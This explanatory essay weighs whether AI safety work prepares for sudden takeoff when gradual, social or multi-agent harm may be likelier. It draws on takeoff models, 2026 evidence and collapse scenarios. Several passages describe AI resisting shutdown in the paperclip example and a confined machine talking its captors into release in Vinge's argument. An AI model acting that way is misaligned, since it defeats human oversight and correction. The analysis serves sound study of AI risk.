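# Whether AI safety work prepares for the wrong kind of event

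## The argument that AI safety prepares for the wrong event

Critics now argue that AI safety, the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, has prepared for the wrong event. Much of the field's early work concerned a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman too fast for institutions to respond. In the usual story, a single system improves itself and escapes human control. Growth in capability from AI systems improving AI systems is called an intelligence explosion, and the technological singularity is the supposed point at which self-accelerating technology makes the future unpredictable to people. The critics think the likelier danger builds up slowly, works through society, or arises from many AI systems at once.

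In March 2026, three members of a Google research team argued that thinking of AI as a "monolithic singularity" produces "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist" (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*). They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) working together, not from one giant mind. They also published the essay in the journal *Science*.

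Evans and colleagues make a sweeping charge in the essay, but they do not name the policies they have in mind. The only safety method they criticise by name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people preferred. They compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they object that a one-to-one relationship cannot scale to billions of agents. Extending the charge to the whole field requires describing how the field is preparing.

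### Containment, value alignment and regulation

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and do. For example, a programmer might let a coding assistant edit the files in one folder and block its internet access, so that a mistake can damage only that folder. In a wider sense, containment also includes limiting who can use a system, as when a developer offers a powerful model only to customers it has vetted.

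Value alignment means making a system's aims and conduct fit human intentions or values. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulty as a gap between the reward people intend and the reward they specify. Suppose a company wants a telephone assistant to solve customers' problems but rewards it for short calls. The assistant learns to hang up, which keeps calls short but leaves the problems unsolved.

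Regulation places legal duties on the people who build, sell or use AI. One rule might require an employer to check its software for bias before using it to rank job applicants. Another might require a developer to test a very large model before releasing it.

The coding assistant, the telephone assistant and the hiring software do not involve a machine that outgrows human control. This slightly weakens the charge that AI safety prepares for the wrong event, but does not refute it, because a tool can have ordinary uses and still be designed around an extreme case.

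### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument can be reconstructed as follows, with a name for each premise:

1. (Design) Researchers and lawmakers designed containment, value alignment and AI regulation for a sudden takeoff by one system.
2. (Forecast) The event to expect is gradual, social, or spread over many systems.
3. (Mismatch) Preparations for a sudden takeoff do little against gradual, social or many-system harm, or they displace work on it.

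Therefore, the preparations are misdirected.

Evans and colleagues state something close to Design and Forecast. They leave most of Mismatch for the reader to supply.

The best support for Design comes from inside the industry. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write that most current safety and alignment methods assume a single powerful system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do. Their examples include human feedback, value alignment and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. The field's history also supports Design. Andrus and colleagues trace AI safety partly to old worries about a technological singularity, and they found that the field rarely examined social questions except where humanity's survival was at stake.

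Both sources support less than Design asserts. A method can be meant for one system without being meant for a *sudden* event, and Tomašev and colleagues note that developers routinely apply these methods to today's language models. Andrus and colleagues report another motive for the field, the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. Regulation fits the premise worst, because the approach behind the draft EU AI Act doesn't presuppose a takeoff. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) traces the draft to an older style of regulation, in which an agency scores firms or activities as high, medium or low risk and directs its inspectors accordingly.

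If Design is false, the critics lose their explanation of how the field went wrong. They can still argue that containment, alignment and regulation are inadequate for what is coming, whatever they were designed for. That objection matters more in practice, and it depends only on Forecast and Mismatch.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any single transformative advance in AI. But gradual progress alone does not establish this danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two speakers who start from gradual, human-guided development and conclude that a sudden takeover is unlikely. In a related chain, the absence of a fast takeoff gives society time to observe, debate and respond. These sceptics infer from slow progress that there is less to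 fear. To infer a different danger instead, critics of AI safety must also assume that society will have this time and fail to use it.

The critics also differ on which event they forecast. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, rejects the smooth decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe because it leaves out organised resistance and conflict. He thinks the *expectation* of a technological singularity could itself cause an abrupt social break. Evidence for slow economic displacement is not evidence for a political upheaval, and preparation that does not cover one may well address the other.

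If Forecast is false and a takeoff by one system is the likelier event, the conclusion fails even if Design and Mismatch are true, because the field's narrow tools were built for that event. Even if a takeoff is less likely than gradual harm, it could still deserve preparation. For illustration, an event one-tenth as likely but ten times as damaging has the same expected harm. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, takes a position of this sort. He expects institutions to absorb AI's typical effects, as they absorbed those of earlier technologies, but he does not rule out an extreme break. So he wants audits and standards for ordinary uses, and capability thresholds, staged deployment and kill-switches for extreme ones. If he is right, the conclusion survives only as a claim that the field prepares too much for takeoff and too little for AI's other effects.

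The charge of mismatch combines two complaints, that safety work is ineffective and that it displaces other work, and each needs different evidence. The objection that human feedback cannot scale to billions of agents is a complaint about effectiveness. So is the argument against restricting access to powerful models that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint and that comparable models become widely available within months. They accept that AI misuse is a real risk and that a delay of a few months could help defenders prepare. But they object to making the chokepoint the main defence, because a society that has relied on it will have little protection once it fails.

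An older complaint is that alignment work diverts attention and resources from other problems. When Britain was preparing to host an AI safety summit, The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* included the argument that Silicon Valley's focus on alignment neglects bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. This could be true even if the charge of ineffectiveness is false, because an alignment technique might reduce some present harms and still absorb money and talent that would reduce them further if used elsewhere. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, more harshly, that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. To establish this, they have to show that such measures would do damage, not merely waste resources.

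If Mismatch is false, the field aimed at one event but also prepared for another. Design and Forecast could then both be correct, but "misdirected" would describe the researchers' expectations, not the value of their work.

### What "kind of event" runs together

The argument so far simply divides events into sudden and gradual ones. Some of the academic literature is more careful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies risks along separate dimensions. Its entry for gradual loss of control has fixed values on some of them (unintentional, many agents, non-linear) and lists others as variable. Kasirzadeh distinguishes her two types of risk by the source of the disturbance, how it spreads and how the catastrophe develops. Five properties of an event seem most useful for judging safety measures.

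The speed of an event matters relative to how quickly institutions can respond. One of Makrehchi's tests is whether labour markets, education and law adapt to AI within years or break down within months. The number of systems determines whether there is a single system to contain or align. The cause may be technical, such as a system with the wrong objective, or social, such as a panic or a political movement, and retraining a model does not calm a panic. A visible threshold gives a law or a company policy a point at which to take effect. If the damage is reversible, a late response can still work, so people can wait for evidence before acting.

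These writers describe events that combine the properties in different ways. Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe "decisive" if one abrupt event causes it, and "accumulative" if many smaller harms weaken society until it fails. A "patchwork AGI" is a network of limited agents that together have general ability.

| Event | Speed | Systems | Main cause | Visible threshold | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
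| Decisive risk (Kasirzadeh) | Abrupt | One | Technical | Yes, a decisive moment | No |
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Slow build-up, abrupt end | Many | Technical and social harms that compound | Hard to detect before the collapse | Not after the collapse |
| Patchwork AGI (Tomašev and colleagues) | Slow or sudden | Many | Technical and economic | Possibly none | Open |
| Social singularity (Jedlička) | Abrupt | Any number | Social | People react before any technical threshold | Open |

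Accumulative risk combines slow and fast change, so it doesn't fit a simple contrast between the two. In Kasirzadeh's account, harms wear down markets, democratic institutions and public trust over a long period, and then a modest shock sets off a rapid collapse. Someone who looked only at the collapse would call the event sudden.

A fast event can also involve many systems. Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of agents producing a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent collects market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third analyses the trends, while a coordinating agent assigns these tasks and writes up the results. Tomašev and colleagues think that general ability could appear suddenly if somebody introduced a much better coordinator across a large network of such agents, one that could match each task to the agent with the right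 skill. The specialised agents would be as capable as before, so a laboratory that tested them one at a time would find nothing new. The researchers therefore recommend watching what groups of agents can do and how quickly that grows.

A slow event can become irreversible. Jedlička's example is fossil fuels and the combustion engine, whose effect on the climate became clear only after societies had come to depend on them. There was no takeover and no single machine to switch off. Economists use the term lock-in for cases where investment, habit and the need to coordinate with others keep a choice in place even when a better one exists. Railway gauges are a smaller example. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union victory helped make one of them the standard that later builders followed. A government that handed its benefits decisions to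 AI systems, and then let go the staff who knew how to make those decisions, could get stuck in a similar way without ever facing an emergency.

These cases pose problems for both sides. The network with a new coordinator moves as fast as any takeoff, but a safety test that examines one model at a time would miss it. With fossil fuels, people had decades to act, and early restraint would still have been very valuable because late correction is so expensive. Defenders of AI safety usually make this argument for precaution when they discuss sudden takeoff, but it depends on whether the change is irreversible rather than how fast it happens.

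### The defenders' two replies

People who defend the existing preparations have two answers, and each is aimed at a different premise.

One reply to Mismatch is that safety work has spillover, meaning that a measure designed for one kind of event also helps against another. Tomašev and colleagues provide an example, although they criticise single-system thinking. Their plan for networks of agents applies containment on a larger scale. It would separate markets of AI agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have people verify actions such as payments before they take effect. It would also keep the safeguards on each individual agent. Kasirzadeh sees spillover in the opposite direction, because researchers worked on making models interpretable to deal with social harms, and related work is now used to study existential ones. She wants both central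 oversight of advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors, and she regards the two as complementary.

The reply to Forecast is that a takeoff remains possible. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that strict "speed limits" hold back AI progress and that people could manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reports that leading developers believe machines have begun to accelerate their own evolution. Several critics concede part of the point. Jedlička does not rule out takeover attempts by AI systems, and Evans and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion is in a sense already here, though they expect it to be plural and social. Defenders who rely on this reply have to show only that a takeoff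 by one system is probable enough, given the damage it would do, to justify preparing for it, even if it is not the most likely outcome.

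## How a sudden takeoff would work, and how likely it looks in 2026

The belief that a takeoff is possible rests on a mechanism that the mathematician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good imagined a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

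Building on Good's argument, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993). He argued that people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them through the survival and death of animals. Machines that ran such tests even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He suspected that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible for it.

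Vinge later distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) was hopeful about the soft kind, but he compared the hard kind to an earthquake or an avalanche and doubted that anyone could plan for it.

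In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the takeoff as the period from when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability to when it far exceeds the combined ability of humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, sets out his three takeoff speeds. The last column below follows Bostrom's own discussion of them.

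| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one policy after another, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply laws and systems that already exist |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing that someone had not prepared in advance |

Bostrom's question of how fast AI would go from human level to superintelligence is separate from the question of when it will reach human level. Someone could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect superintelligence to follow within a weekend. His categories also don't closely match how fast governments can act. Bostrom would call an eight-month takeoff moderate, but it would still be sudden for a legislature, since many laws take more than a year to pass.

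### One equation, three futures

Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, and it can rise or fall as work goes on. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last few pieces are easy again because few places remain.

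At first, people do the work of designing the system. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system does most of that work itself. From then on, a more intelligent system also applies more optimization power to improving itself, which is the feedback Good had in mind.

A simple version of the fraction shows how much depends on resistance. Suppose that the AI does all of its own design work, so that doubling its intelligence, I, doubles the optimization power. Suppose also that resistance changes in proportion to I^(−a). Dividing one by the other gives

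dI/dt = c·I^(1+a)

Here dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence grows, and c sets the initial pace. The exponent a describes how the difficulty of research changes as the system improves. If a is zero, the difficulty stays constant. Adding a given amount of intelligence always takes the same design effort, and growth speeds up only because a more intelligent system supplies more of that effort. If a is negative, research gets harder as the system improves, and if a is positive, it gets easier.

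Let I start at 1 and let c be 0.7 a year, which makes intelligence double about once a year when a is zero. The equation then gives these levels:

| Time | a = −0.5 | a = 0 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 33 | No value: infinite after about 2.9 years |

The third curve becomes infinite at a point mathematicians call a pole. For any positive a, the pole comes after 1/(a·c) years, which here is 1/(0.5 × 0.7), or about 2.9 years. Nobody expects a machine to become infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop describing the machine by then. The question is how intelligent the machine will be when the equation stops applying.

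In this model, one exponent determines whether the curve reaches infinity in finite time. After a year, though, the three futures stand at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.4, and it could easily be impossible to tell them apart with a rough measure of intelligence. Continuous growth can also be very fast, because its speed depends on c. With a at zero and c at 7 instead of 0.7, growth is still exponential and has no pole, but the machine improves about 1,100-fold in the first year.

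### Does AI research get easier or harder?

Economists have studied something close to the exponent a for decades to learn whether research keeps producing gains. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how recent models of AI progress are based on this work. The models often track AI's computing efficiency, A, instead of its intelligence. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research.

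Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles the output. A parameter λ, at most 1, measures how much of the extra effort counts. Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, and a second parameter, β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so the exponent a is λ − β.

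A pole therefore requires λ to be greater than β. For illustration, if λ were 0.8 and β were 0.5, a would be 0.3 and the curve would have a pole. If β were 1 instead, a would be −0.2 and growth would be slower than exponential. People who argue over "returns to research" disagree about whether the extra research that better AI makes possible outweighs the growing difficulty of the next discovery.

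Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI workers grows rapidly but their ability stays the same. Real systems might also become more capable, which would make the model an underestimate. But efficiency could also rise sharply without producing an AI that surpasses humans across the board. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and even unlimited computing power might do little for other tasks.

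Ord's main objection to the standard equation is that it assumes every improvement feeds into the next one immediately, whereas AI development goes in rounds. Developers train a model, use it to help design another, and then train that one. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose that each round adds the square of the system's current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It grows very quickly but is still finite after every round, whereas a continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after one unit of time.

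Ord proves that a pole requires ability to grow without limit and the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs doing research took two years to double the speed of computers, and then ran twice as fast themselves, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together would take four years.

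In practice, Ord expects the rounds to stop shrinking once they reach some minimum length. New chip-making technology can take decades to develop, and a better way of training a large model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord doubts that this alone would improve the system very much. He sketches a path where AI progress speeds up as machines replace human researchers, settles into much faster exponential growth, and eventually levels off.

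This is a good reason to doubt a pole, but it doesn't rule out very fast growth. In the example above, six-month rounds would still produce a rise of more than three million-fold in two and a half years. Ord himself warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

### Why early writers wanted the safeguards first

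Engineers usually make technology safer by learning from its failures. When a bridge collapses or an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers improve the next design. Under the early model of takeoff, engineers couldn't rely on this method, because they might not get a second attempt once a machine far exceeded human ability.

Under Good's condition about docility, people can rely on the machine to explain how to control it only if it is willing to, and they have to make it willing before it becomes more capable than they are. Bostrom concluded more generally that in a fast takeoff, humanity's fate depends on preparations already in place. In the slowest of the fast takeoffs, someone might have time for one simple action, but only if it was planned beforehand.

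Ord adds two reasons that hold even if the takeoff lasts for months. A single AI system with the wrong aims could corrupt every successor it helped build. If each new model is far more capable than the one before, society also loses the chance to learn from moderately capable models, whose failures it could survive.

Vinge wanted safeguards early but did not trust them, and he thought confinement could not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the captors would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way to give them helpful-sounding advice that led to release. He also expected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He hoped that people could keep up by using computers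 to improve human intelligence.

The case for finishing safeguards beforehand is much weaker if the takeoff is slow. Bostrom, one of the field's founders, conceded that most early preparations would then become obsolete, because people would find better solutions along the way. Critics who say that the field prepared for the wrong event are therefore relying on a point that he granted. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is also about speed. *Why They Disagree* compares the reasoning of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ on how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

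### Hanson, Christiano and the case for a slower rise

The economist Robin Hanson has doubted the early model for almost as long as Vinge's version has existed. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge and a young Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated Vinge's singularity on an email list. Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky, by then a leading advocate of AI safety research, argued the matter at length on a shared blog.

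Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement breaks the usual patterns. Human engineers do not redesign the brains they use for engineering. Once a machine can do that, each gain improves the process that produces the next one. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where a chain reaction dies out if the pile is below a critical size and sustains itself above it. One project might pass that point while its rivals stayed just below it.

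Hanson replied that powerful minds, like rich economies, depend on a huge number of small innovations. Most of these arise in different places and spread through trade and copying. To overtake everyone else, one project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, and he saw no reason to think a few insights into intelligence would allow that.

Hanson also expected fast change. He noted that farming and then industry had each made the economy grow many times faster than before, and he thought machine intelligence could bring another such jump, after which the world economy might double in as little as a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen in one exceptional machine or across the economy. This matters for safety because a laboratory can confine a single machine, but it has no way to confine growth that is spread across the economy.

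The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, and people will put it to use. He therefore expected the world to change a great deal before the most powerful systems arrive. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would thus mean growth of about 19% a year, which is several times the recent world average and faster than the world economy has ever grown.

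Bostrom suggested that a machine that reached human level might improve quickly by using easily available resources, for example by reading the whole internet or running on much more hardware. In *Superintelligence 6*, one commenter asked why the developers would not already have used those resources. A defender of Bostrom's idea replied that machines below some level might be unable to use them. Another argued that a machine that reasoned as well as a person would already be superhuman, because it would also have a computer's speed and memory.

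The evidence so far mostly supports the sceptical commenter. Language models took in much of the internet long before anyone could say they matched human experts, and developers did not leave hardware in reserve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. A sudden leap from unused resources is hard to imagine when companies are already buying all the hardware they can. The reply about speed and memory has also proved partly right, since today's models know about far more subjects than any person but still make mistakes that few people would.

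### The evidence of 2026

Much of the public evidence that a takeoff has begun comes from people who run AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world was in its foothills. These people know more about unreleased systems than outsiders do, but they also need investors to believe them. Axios, which reported the remarks, noted that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. No company had a system that could repeatedly help build stronger successors with minimal human guidance.

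In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

A quarter of the work is a striking share after six months, but it does not imply a large acceleration. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Likewise, automating 90% of the work would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast. Real research won't match these figures exactly, because people can rearrange their work and AI systems need time too. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a modest effect today is weak evidence against a large one later. Even if automation proceeds smoothly,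 progress could accelerate sharply near the end, when the last human bottlenecks disappear.

Another widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it for each model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. That looks like acceleration, but the leading systems have now reached the limit of what the tests can measure. The tasks extend only to 16 hours of human work, and in May 2026 METR put one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

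Ord has a deeper worry about time horizons, which he compares to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. If a system's chance of failing in any hour drops from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, the average time between failures rises from 10 hours to 100 and then to 1,000. A plot of those durations shows explosive growth, even though hourly reliability is only rising gently towards 100%. Even an infinite horizon would show only that a system never failed at this type of computer work. The system could still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

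He also warns against reading too much into a rising growth rate. Suppose that some measure of intelligence grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the standard equation, these figures would suggest a pole ahead, but they also fit a curve that never has one. Whether there is a pole depends on how the system behaves throughout its growth, so no measurement from a short stretch can confirm or rule out an explosion. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, since a rapid fall in these would be more informative.

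Some of the year's most impressive AI results were in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct but denies that they show a machine on its way to improving itself without limit.

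Klainerman, a mathematician, grants that some AI systems already improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. He compares this work to attempts to make life from simple chemicals. Chemists can produce many of a cell's components but cannot make them sustain one another, and reactions that work alone may fail in combination. He also asks what score a machine could have been trained to raise that would have led it to calculus or the theory of evolution. He expects the major new ideas in AI to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future.

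His comparison shows a real gap between improving a part under human direction and running the whole process unaided, but it is weaker as a forecast. Chemists have worked on the origin of life for seventy years with limited success, while the share of AI research that machines can do has been rising quickly. A dangerous acceleration also doesn't require a machine that can make an advance as large as calculus. In the efficiency models that Ord describes, AI systems only need to keep finding ordinary improvements faster than those improvements get harder to find.

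### Experiments that intelligence cannot hurry

The most direct recent argument against a takeoff in hours or days is that facts about the physical world take time to establish. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. A better thinker might have predicted it sooner, but somebody would still have had to build the accelerator. Similarly, however brilliant Archimedes was, he could not have arrived at relativity without the observations and mathematics of the next two thousand years.

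Luuk tested the idea in a simulation. An artificial researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which only some lead anywhere. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that its next choice succeeds is

β + (1 − β)·r

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a researcher with β = 0.9 has a 91% chance of picking a productive one and a researcher with β = 0.1 has a 19% chance, so the better researcher advances almost five times as fast. If only one in a thousand is productive, the better researcher is almost nine times as fast. The advantage can never exceed nine, the ratio of the two intelligence levels. Choosing well avoids wasted tests, but the useful tests still have to run. When Luuk made every test take 100 times longer, to represent physical rather than digital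 experiments, even a researcher that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish instead of about 9.

Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for believers in a fast takeoff. If the remaining problems are easy, superintelligence has little advantage, because ordinary researchers solve them quickly too. If the problems are hard, its advantage is large, but mostly because everyone else is so slow. A large advantage over people therefore doesn't imply rapid progress. In one pair of simulations, harder problems raised superintelligence's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times, while the time it needed hardly changed.

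The simulation illustrates the argument but cannot establish it. The limit of nine follows directly from the numbers Luuk assigned to the two researchers. If the weaker one had started at 0.001, the limit would have been 900. He also assumed that intelligence affects only which test to run, not how long the test takes or how much it reveals, but a clever experimenter may find a quicker test or one that settles ten questions at once. Luuk acknowledges that the model does not describe real AI systems and leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

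He makes a larger exception for purely digital work, where a test can take seconds. AI research is largely digital, so although experimental delay is a strong objection to a machine inventing new weapons or nanotechnology over a weekend, it is a much weaker objection to one becoming far better at writing software over a few months. Some delay remains even there because large models take a long time to train, and Ord expects this to set the minimum generation time.

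A takeoff within hours or days looks unlikely on present evidence. It would require rounds of improvement far shorter than today's training runs, and transforming the physical world that quickly would also require experiments that take almost no time. A rise over months or a few years is much harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, a single leading machine, or a discovery that nobody saw coming.

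MacAskill describes how existing trends alone could produce such a rise. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while he estimates that the total amount of AI thinking has been growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI does about as much research as humans, total research effort must begin to grow at roughly the AI rate. He expects this to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with larger gains in mathematics and computing than in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

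Laws and committees would not speed up to match. MacAskill imagines the events of the last hundred years happening in ten. The bombing of Hiroshima would come less than four months after the launch of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Some delays are also required by law. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, and it did so even for the Covid vaccines.

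## How people could lose influence gradually

People could lose control even if AI improved slowly, not only in a takeoff, where it improves faster than they can respond. Kasirzadeh describes a society that collapses after AI damages it in many small ways. Kulveit and colleagues describe one that keeps working, and may even grow richer, while people have less and less say in what it does.

### How small harms could end in collapse

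The standard example of what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers and factories to make more paperclips, and stops people from switching it off because that would end production. Each gain makes the next one easier. The machine can reach every important part of society, so no part stays strong enough to stop it.

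An accumulative catastrophe can happen without such a machine. Damage in one area, such as elections or financial markets, spreads to related areas. Conditions may improve for a while, but over time society gets worse at repairing itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, AI assistants run much of daily life, and AI-written propaganda adapts to each person's reactions. People struggle to tell whether a document or a message from a friend is real. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Democracies monitor their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves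 in case someone is watching.

Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. A universal basic income was supposed to help, but companies resisted the taxes that would have paid for it. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

None of these harms would end civilisation on its own, but each weakens a protection against the others. Voters who disagree about basic facts cannot easily agree on better security or a fairer tax. Citizens who fear surveillance are less likely to expose a government's mistakes. Rival blocs have less reason to warn each other about cyberattacks, and people who have learned to distrust official messages may ignore a true one.

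After more than a decade of accumulating damage, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and sets off a collapse. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have turned groups against each other, which makes order harder to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

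The earlier damage could make collapse much more likely even if shocks get no worse. Suppose that a shock leads to collapse only if four independent safeguards all fail: backup power, solvent banks, trusted news and help from abroad. If each fails in one shock out of ten, all four fail in one shock out of 10,000. If years of damage raise each failure rate to one in two, all four fail in one shock out of 16, so a shock is 625 times as likely to end in collapse. Real safeguards also tend to fail together, since banks, for example, need electricity, and this raises the odds of collapse further.

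The story illustrates Kasirzadeh's theory less clearly than the calculation does. In the theory, a modest shock is enough to cause the collapse, but a coordinated attack on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the story's collapse comes from the accumulated harms and how much from the size of the attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that damage spreads, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent. Economies recovered, and international connections also helped deliver vaccines.

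She accepts that accumulating harms are hard to model and that researchers do not yet know which warning signs would show that a society was near its limit. She proposes studying these problems through monitoring and computer simulations. The scenario describes one way catastrophe could happen, but so far it gives no basis for estimating how likely that is.

### Why institutions serve people at all

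Gradual disempowerment could happen without a blackout or a crash. Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and governments give people much of what they want, however imperfectly. This is partly because people steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot function without people.

A ruler who cared nothing for children might still build schools, because the state needs skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may protect them more than elections do. People easily overlook it because every society so far has had it. Even the most brutal governments have needed human guards and officials, who could sometimes refuse an order.

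AI could remove this dependence. If machines do the work, fight wars and run offices better or more cheaply, institutions that use them will tend to outcompete those that keep using people. No AI system has to plot against anyone for this to happen. One system might cut a company's costs and another might speed up a ministry's decisions, both as their users asked, and together they could leave most people with nothing that the company or the ministry needs.

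### The economy, culture and the state

Companies grow, ship and sell coffee because people buy it, and people can afford it because companies pay them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and workers have received close to 60% of gross domestic product for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of the work, most money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

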